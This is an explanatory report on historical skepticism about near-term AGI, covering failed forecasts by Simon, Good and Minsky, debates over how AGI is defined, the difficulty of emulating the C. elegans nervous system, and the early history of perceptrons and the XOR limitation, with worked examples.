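# Historical skepticism about near-term AGI: failed forecasts, neural networks and brain simulation since the 1950s

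## What is the historical argument against near-term AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The founding workshop of artificial intelligence (AI) took place at Dartmouth College in 1956, and some researchers of that generation thought AGI was a couple of decades away. Seventy years later, researchers are still forecasting it, and a few people think it is already here. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, as George Musser reported that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

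Some skeptics point out that experts have predicted human-level machines before and been wrong. Others point to the difficulty of simulating *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons (nerve cells). Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful copy of its nervous system in a computer. These skeptics argue that if a worm is this hard to simulate, simulating a human mind looks hopeless.

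People often combine the argument about how well people forecast with the separate argument about biology, as the computer scientist Peter Kassan did in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 essay for *Skeptic* magazine. Either argument could fail even if the other holds.

### What the forecasts are about

The term "AGI" is newer than the oldest forecasts. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on military automation that almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it again around 2002 as a book title. Researchers in the 1960s wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", or about machines that could do any work a man can do. Anyone who lists these as failed AGI forecasts has to check each time that the older wording is close enough in meaning to "AGI".

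People today also disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets a much lower bar. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, as Musser recounts, that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick at all, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. In a small poll of 103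 AI researchers in October 2026, which Playtech covered in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists.

Whether a forecast of AGI came true depends on the standard used to score it. A prediction of AGI by 2025 would have come true early by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but the best machine that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was a little over halfway to AGI by theirs.

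Surveys of AI researchers tend to use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is the qualification. HLMI is harder to meet than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

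Other authors have used HLMI more loosely. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a late online copy of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, defines HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they worried that "artificial general intelligence" would tie the questionnaire to a particular camp. They later admitted that they should have said what "most" meant.

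Wording can shift a forecast by half a century. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports results from the latest round of the researcher survey, completed at the end of 2024. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, a question that sounds nearly the same, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Without the definition behind a forecast, both the forecast and any complaint that it failed are close to useless.

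### Networks, wiring diagrams and copies of brains

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed rule. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ puts out

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the rule. Take two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −0.1, set b to zero, and let f keep positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. The sum is 0.5 − 0.2, so the unit puts out 0.3. Change the second weight to −0.3 and the sum drops below zero, so the unit puts out nothing. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over and over, until the whole network's outputs come closer to the wanted ones. That is all "learning" means here. A large language model, the kind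 of program behind ChatGPT, is a very big network of this sort whose training task is to predict the next word in a text.

These units were inspired by nerve cells but do not model them. Research on actual nervous systems starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, biologists usually preserve a dead animal's nervous tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The map shows very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one cell acts on the next.

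*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between simulating and emulating a brain, which people usually lump together. The distinction follows a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the brain when it has the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An *emulation* gives the same outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons or molecules.

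Their example is a language model trained only on one person's diary. It could write new entries in the writer's style and with the writer's opinions, and it might fool a friend on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. The diary model cannot do this because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

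Zanichelli and colleagues add that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Researchers have to measure how faithfully it matches the animal, so the statement "nobody has simulated the worm" is too vague to check. Existing models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, including its zigzag crawl, but nobody has a faithful emulation.

### The argument from failed forecasts

With the terms in place, the first skeptical argument goes like this:

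1. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have predicted human-level machines within a few decades or less.
2. They were wrong. The dates passed and the machines did not appear.
3. Today's forecasts of near-term AGI resemble those predictions.
4. A forecast deserves about as much trust as similar forecasts have earned.
5. So today's forecasts of near-term AGI deserve little trust.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) had often encountered this view, so he tested it against the original texts of the old predictions in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The reasoning is respectable. If a builder promises a kitchen in six weeks but his last five took four months each, it is wise to plan for four months. Forecasters call the past kitchens a reference class, the set of earlier cases they treat as comparable when predicting a new one.

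The method works only if the new forecasts resemble the old ones, so that resemblance needs testing. A skeptic can point out that the forecasters belong to the same profession, that they again predict AGI within a few decades, and that their confidence again follows a run of striking demonstrations. Someone who disagrees can ask what the old forecasts were based on, what machines could do at the time, and whether either still holds. People can also dispute which past episodes count as failed AGI forecasts. Muehlhauser, for instance, concluded that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists in a narrow field. If he is right, the disappointment that followed was not a failed forecast of AGI.

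The second premise also supports the argument less than it seems to. Until a technology exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed is wrong, whether the technology will arrive soon or never. For example, all the expired forecasts of powered flight were wrong the day before the first aeroplane flew.

The unreliability of expert forecasts is a reason to discount them, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. A person who throws out every expert forecast is left with whatever she would have believed without them. To conclude that AGI will come late, a skeptic also needs the premise that forecasters err mostly by naming dates that are too early, which anyone can check against the record.

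### The argument from the worm

The second argument needs no forecasters at all:

1. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986.
2. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of its nervous system.
3. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a faithful emulation of it is much further off.
4. Building a machine with human-level intelligence requires copying a human brain.
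5. So machines with human-level intelligence are far off.

Most of the argument's emotional force comes from the ratio in the third premise, which is nearly 300 million to one. But the conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which people who cite the worm often leave unstated. Without that premise, the worm example is relevant to neuroscience but not to when anyone will build AGI.

In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that a computer can imitate any other machine, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly and completely. Nobody could describe the human brain that way. This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain will be slow, but it leaves open whether a machine could do the same intellectual work in another way.

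The definition at the start of this report covers only what a machine can do, so a simulation that matches human outputs would count as AGI without emulating a brain. A skeptic can reply with the diary example, in which the model did well on familiar material but failed on the question its text had not covered. If every machine that only matches outputs fails this way in new situations, then a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work might have to reproduce the causes of those outputs after all. Researchers can test whether machines built without copying a brain do fail this way.

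### Two lines of research under one name

Some of the worm argument's appeal comes from the use of "neural network" and "neuron" for parts of both animals and programs. AI research has long had two lines of work that share these words. In one, engineers build networks that learn to do a task and judge them by how well they do it. In the other, neuroscientists and modellers try to reproduce a real nervous system and judge a model by how well it matches the animal. Engineers would count a network that translates perfectly as a success even if it resembled no brain.

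The confusion between neural networks and brain simulation is old. In 1963 Shannon divided attempts to imitate the brain into a logical approach, a heuristic one that relied on rules of thumb, and a neurological one that built networks of simulated nerve cells. He expected nothing spectacular from the neurological approach for a decade or two without a breakthrough in knowledge of how nerves work. That was a sensible view of brain models, but it overlooked the possibility that a network might become useful while remaining a bad model of a brain. More than forty years later, Kassan still grouped neural networks and brain simulation together as "connectionism".

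Zanichelli and colleagues show how far typical artificial neural networks are from brain emulation. They grade models on several scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. The typical artificial neural network is their example of the lowest grade on two of these scales, because it has only one type of neuron and doesn't model time.

The two lines have also moved at very different speeds. Engineers also stalled for long periods, but their recent progress has been fast. The jump from 27% to 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues found took two years. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.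 OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

The tools for brain simulation have improved enormously, but a complete simulation still doesn't exist. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of neural activity a recording can capture at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from roughly $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Yet no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes, the brief electrical pulses many neurons use to signal.

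The difference in speed reflects staffing and data as well as difficulty. The same authors estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Their data is also much scarcer. Engineers can train a language model on text that people have already written, but modelling the worm requires recordings from living worms, and the best of those cover about half of its 300 neurons.

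## What did AI researchers predict between 1955 and 1973?

The argument from failed forecasts relies on a few quotations. Most of the important ones come from three men: Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and computing's Turing Award; the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good; and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. All three were too optimistic, but their quotations aren't equally good evidence of it. Some have no date, one is usually quoted without the rest of its paragraph, and a journalist may have made up the most extravagant one.

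### The Dartmouth summer

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for money to run a "2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer. Lists of failed AI predictions often begin with this proposal.

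The 1956 Dartmouth summer conference was a letdown. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave the organisers half of the $15,000 they wanted, but only in December, when most of the people they hoped to invite already had summer plans. Some never came, most of the rest made short visits that didn't all overlap, and nobody did any real joint work. McCarthy could name only a few results, including an idea of Minsky's that led to a geometry-proving program by 1959 and a borrowed technique that McCarthy later built into the programming language Lisp.

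McCarthy and his co-authors badly misjudged the size of the job in their Dartmouth proposal, but they did not make a failed forecast of AGI. They promised only progress on one or more of the problems they listed, and they gave no date for a human-level machine. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) are therefore a little harsh in calling the Dartmouth predictions very wrong. They argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that every task on the list turned out to be much harder than the proposers claimed.

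Armstrong and colleagues point out that the proposers were the group anyone in 1955 would have picked as best placed to judge what computers could do. They included the founder of information theory and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. This should worry anyone who relies on experts for such predictions.

### Simon's ten years and his twenty

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk he had prepared with Allen Newell at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh. They published it the next year in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The talk contained four predictions with a ten-year deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

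In 1957, Herbert Simon famously predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. Colton (2007) was still measuring the state of the art against this prediction forty years after its deadline.

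The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value". It is hard to say whether it came true, because the answer depends on which critics count. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon told his audience that a competent judge found the results interesting.

The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. This did not happen in the predicted time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder was sympathetic to Simon's ideas, ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Psychologists accepted these ideas only after they had personal computers in their laboratories, from the late 1970s.

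None of the four predictions is a forecast of AGI. Simon came closest to one when he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He didn't give a date. Muehlhauser infers from the other predictions in the talk that Simon meant a few decades, which seems reasonable.

The talk annoyed people at the time, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who complained that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without saying what those words meant. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use the words of humans. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again,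 for the reasons he and Newell had published in 1958. He didn't explain why he counted them a success. One could defend his view by scoring the direction of the predictions and ignoring their dates, but the dates matter to someone judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

In his most quoted sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In 1980, machines were still far from being able to do this. The entry *simon-1965* in AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of failed forecasts, dates the sentence to 1965 and therefore puts the deadline at 1985.

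The entry also leaves out the surrounding passage, in which Simon used the economic idea of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people and machines would do. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or clear 2 metres of rubble in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or clear 1 metre. The machine is faster at both. But the firm loses the chance to process 50 invoices for every metre the machine clears, and only 10 for every metre the person clears, so the person should clear the rubble. Simon expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving that no one had reduced to a procedure.

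Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. He is right about HLMI in the strict sense, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, because Simon thought they wouldn't be. The context does less to weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, because comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do all of it, as the invoice example shows. Simon's sentence still counts as a failed forecast of capability, but people who quote it as a prediction that human work would vanish by 1980 have misread it.

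### Good keeps moving the date

Good gave dates four times in eleven years, and his record is the most instructive of the period because he stated his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "explosion" of progress to follow, which people now call an intelligence explosion. By 1965 he was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Muehlhauser tracked down the four statements:

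| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | Explosive progress in science, driven by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" before 2001 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his expected date sixteen years later, twice the time that had passed. He was learning that the problem was harder than he had thought, but he still underestimated it, and even his last and widest range ended in 2004.

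He had also attached a condition to the first forecast that people tend to leave out. The 20 years applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He therefore left a fair chance that it would take more than a hundred years or never happen.

Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors had been human for only about the last million. From this, I. J. Good inferred in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton's only a little more than that. He estimated the total cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, give or take a factor of ten, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. The estimate depends on the assumption that a physicist's intelligence involves nothing fundamentally new compared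 with a lizard's.

### Minsky, in his own words and in *Life*

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The "may" makes this hard to refute, though Minsky died in 2016 without seeing a machine that most people would say had done it. In 1967 he made a bolder prediction, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers had nearly mastered chess by then, but they still could not do many other intellectual tasks. This is one of the clearest failed predictions of the period, because Minsky published it himself and stated it with conviction.

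A much bolder version, which is often repeated, appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Darrach added that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic.

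Minsky denied having said it, and according to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a rebuttal at the time. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also made errors that can be checked without relying on witnesses. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot, once programmed with basic instructions, could explore the moon for months without further direction from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

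This doesn't prove that Minsky never said anything of the kind. Years later he claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and people tend to remember their old opinions as more reasonable than they were. It is sensible to leave out the *Life* quotation, since a skeptic can make the same case with the 1967 sentence.

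The evidence about McCarthy calls for similar caution. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That may well be true, but it is Moravec's recollection, written 25 years later.

### What the rest of the field expected

The forecasts of three confident men don't show what the whole field expected. Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers contain no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it. Hubert Dreyfus and Claude Shannon both voiced doubts in the 1960s. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group didn't expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider thought that would leave perhaps 15 years in which people and computers worked as partners,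 but he added that it might be 10 or 500.

The only survey from the period came late. In 1973 Donald Michie, who held the chair of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. The survey, from 1972, asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results: 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

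By 1992 the first group was wrong. The other two groups, nearly three quarters of the respondents, had not been refuted, because they expected adult-level machines later. The middle group's deadline passed in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, fell far short of a well-educated adult on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues used, so by that standard the middle group was also wrong. The largest group, which expected a wait of more than half a century, could still be right.

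The field's famous quotations make it seem more reckless than it was, at least by 1972. Armstrong and colleagues think the survey hints that experts who publish forecasts differ from the mainstream of their field, though they admit it is a single data point. The survey is a limited defense of the profession because researchers had already had some hard disappointments by 1972, and the same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960. It also didn't measure how confident they were.

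### Why the optimists believed it

The early programs were impressive at tasks that people associated with cleverness. The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s, searched for proofs in symbolic logic by comparing its current result with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference. Damien Broderick (2000), in a mailing-list post, reports that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. The geometry program that grew out of Dartmouth worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes, according to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Arthur Samuel's program at IBM learned to play checkers. The logician Hao Wang (1960) thought his colleagues had exaggerated the difficulty of mechanising mathematics because they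 underrated what logic and computers could do together.

In 1958, newspapers also made large claims about the perceptron, an early neural network. But Simon's confidence came mostly from programs that manipulated symbols.

Computers could already do work that took a trained mathematician some effort, so it was natural to think that things any child can do would be easier still to automate. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing ordinary English was harder than what computers had already done. Researchers later learned that tasks people find easy are often the harder ones for machines, and that seeing and moving take far more computation than formal reasoning.

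The choice of problems made this mistake harder to catch. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) explains, researchers in those years had almost no way to connect cameras or motors to a computer, so they worked on games, logic and algebra, where a person could type in the problem and the machine could print the answer. These were sensible choices, but they meant that the early successes all came from the part of intelligence that needs no contact with the world, and the optimists extrapolated from those successes to the rest of intelligence.

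Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled in 1983 that the first AI researchers thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers believed that anyone who found these principles in chess could apply them elsewhere. On this view, Simon's chess prediction mattered well beyond chess. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted, with hindsight, that somebody might have thought about all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional.

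### Why small successes stayed small

Almost all of these programs worked by search. At each step the program has some number of possible moves, each move leads to a new position with its own possible moves, and the whole thing branches like a tree. If there are b choices at every step and the solution lies d steps away, the tree has

b × b × … × b = b^d

branches at that depth. Take a proof-finding program that can apply ten rules at each step, on a machine that can try 1,000 sequences of steps a second:

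| Length of proof (d) | Sequences to try (10^d) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 5 steps | 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 10 steps | 10 billion | about 4 months |
| 20 steps | 10^20 | about 3 billion years |

This program found five-step proofs in under two minutes, but twenty-step proofs would take more than a hundred times as long. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion. Because of it, a genuine demonstration could give almost no information about how the program would do on the next harder problem.

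Faster computers improve exhaustive search less than one would expect. If each step offers b options, a machine that is k times faster can search only log k / log b steps deeper in the same time. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s, by a comparison that Muehlhauser cites. In chess, where a player typically has about 35 legal moves, the phone could search just over four moves further ahead than the 704, counting each player's moves separately. Minsky said in 1961 that the 704 might, with more memory, be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", though he doubted it.

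The optimists knew about the problem. McCarthy, Minsky and their co-authors had written in 1955 that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Simon's remedy was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks out the promising branches and ignores the rest. If a heuristic cuts the ten choices at each step to three, the twenty-step proof in theory takes about 40 days instead of 3 billion years. Someone who had just watched this work could understandably feel that the main obstacle was gone.

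But the growth is still exponential. A forty-step proof with three choices per step would take the same machine nearly 400 million years. Programmers also had to devise new heuristics for each new kind of problem. In logic and chess they could at least list the legal moves and define a win, but they could do neither for holding a conversation or recognising a face. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT on this difficulty: people constantly sort what they see into patterns, often without knowing how, yet the programmer had to spell the process out. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell spent much of the rest of his career on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

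Deep Blue eventually beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was vastly more powerful than any computer Simon had in 1957. By the time it won, few people thought that beating the champion would reveal how to build a mind, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

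## Why did neural networks stall twice before they succeeded?

Nobody could write down rules for tasks such as recognising a face, so some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s built artificial neural networks to learn from examples. These networks were famous around 1960, but by 1970 hardly anyone was working on them. They became popular again in the mid-1980s, fell out of favour in the 1990s, and have dominated AI research since about 2012.

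During both stalls, skeptics could cite real failures and still be wrong about what neural networks would eventually do, so the reasons for the stalls matter.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Neural networks go back to a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Because a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, they treated each firing like a statement that is either true or false. They showed that a network of such idealised cells could behave according to almost any logical formula. But they gave no practical procedure for training a network, so a designer had to work out the wiring.

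Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, supplied a way to train neural networks. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I perceptron. It had 400 light sensors, which fed 512 "association units" through largely random wiring, and these fed eight response units that gave the answer. Only the connections to the response units could change. Each adjustable weight was a dial with its own electric motor, and the machine took up a room.

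In July 1958, before the Mark I existed, the US Navy announced in Washington that it was paying for the project. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". But reporters saw a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, which learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and answered correctly 97 times out of 100. The simulation went by how much the lit areas overlapped and, as Olazaran points out, did not recognise the squares as squares. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the field.

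Rosenblatt later compared the journalists to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. That summer Rosenblatt (1958) wrote in his laboratory's magazine that the world was about to see a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* cites a *Times* headline of 13 July announcing that an electronic brain "Teaches Itself", but someone had to tell the machine when it was wrong.

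Some of his other predictions look better now. He told the *Times* that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that after one more difficult step they would translate speech instantly. Neural networks can now do both, though this took more than half a century and many separate advances.

### How a perceptron learns

A response unit with two inputs gives the output y = 1 when

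w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0,

and gives 0 otherwise. As before, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Training compares the output y with the wanted output t and then changes the numbers:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ and new b = b + η(t − y),

where η is the size of the step. If the answer was right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights on its active inputs go up. If it fired when it shouldn't have, they go down.

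Take the function AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Start with all three numbers at zero, set η to 1, and present the four possible pairs in order, again and again. The unit gives 0 every time at first, which is right for the first three pairs. It makes its first mistake on (1, 1):

| Inputs | Sum | Output | Wanted | w₁, w₂, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
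| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |

After ten corrections the unit settles at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −2. Only the input (1, 1) now produces a sum above zero, so the unit has learned AND without anyone choosing the weights.

Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always succeeds in a finite number of steps if some set of weights can do the task. Olazaran reports that the result caused a lot of excitement and surprised Minsky, who didn't believe it at first. Minsky then began to wonder about the tasks that no set of weights could do.

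### The function one layer cannot compute

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A single unit that computes XOR has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Wanted output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. The first condition makes −b zero or more, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist, and neither more training nor a faster computer could find them.

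A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output), with output h₁, fires when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, meaning at least one input is on. Another, with output h₂, fires when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, meaning both are on. The final unit fires when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0. If only one input is on, only h₁ is 1, so the final unit fires. If both are on, h₁ and h₂ cancel out, so it does not fire.

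Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with more layers could do more. But Rosenblatt's rule needs a target output for every unit it trains, and it has none for h₁ and h₂. In this example, a person who already knew the solution chose their values.

We can also infer little about real nerve cells from this limit. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes a 2020 study by Albert Gidon and colleagues. They found that a single dendrite, one of the branches through which a human neuron receives signals, can compute XOR, which a whole layer of perceptron units can't do.

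### Minsky and Papert's book

Rosenblatt's machine could easily compute XOR if one of the fixed association units in front of its adjustable weights happened to detect that both inputs were on. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) therefore asked the harder question of what such a machine can do when each association unit receives only part of the image.

One of their examples was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose every association unit covers only a small patch, and take four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins it up, but changing both leaves it in pieces. If the figure is long enough, no unit covers both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the total. The first figure's total must be zero or less, adding either amount alone must push it above zero, and adding both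 must bring it back to zero or less. These are the four conditions for XOR, with the first figure's total in place of b, and they contradict each other in the same way.

They proved a related result about units that can take input from anywhere in the picture, but only from a limited number of points. To test connectedness, that number has to grow with the picture, and on a 100 by 100 grid some units would each need input from many hundreds of points. The same is true of testing parity, or whether the number of black points is odd or even. An ordinary program can test connectedness by marking one black point, then its black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and then checking whether any black points remain unmarked.

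H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover showed two spirals, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart without tracing them. Block's reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it is less help to someone who wants to build AGI, since people can still trace a spiral or count dots when they need to.

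The theorems were about perceptrons with one adjustable layer. On deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called checking it an important research problem. Ways of training several layers already existed. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter from a university course on neural networks, lists a layer-by-layer method that Ivakhnenko and Lapa published in 1965 and Shun'ichi Amari's 1967 proposal to correct all the layers in small steps that reduce the error. Amari published in Japanese, and few people in the West knew about his work until much later.

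### Did the book kill the perceptron?

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, but that *Perceptrons*, his book with Papert, "put a stop to those". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, also write that the book soon caused funding for neural networks to dwindle to almost nothing. According to the course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the decline lasted about 15 years.

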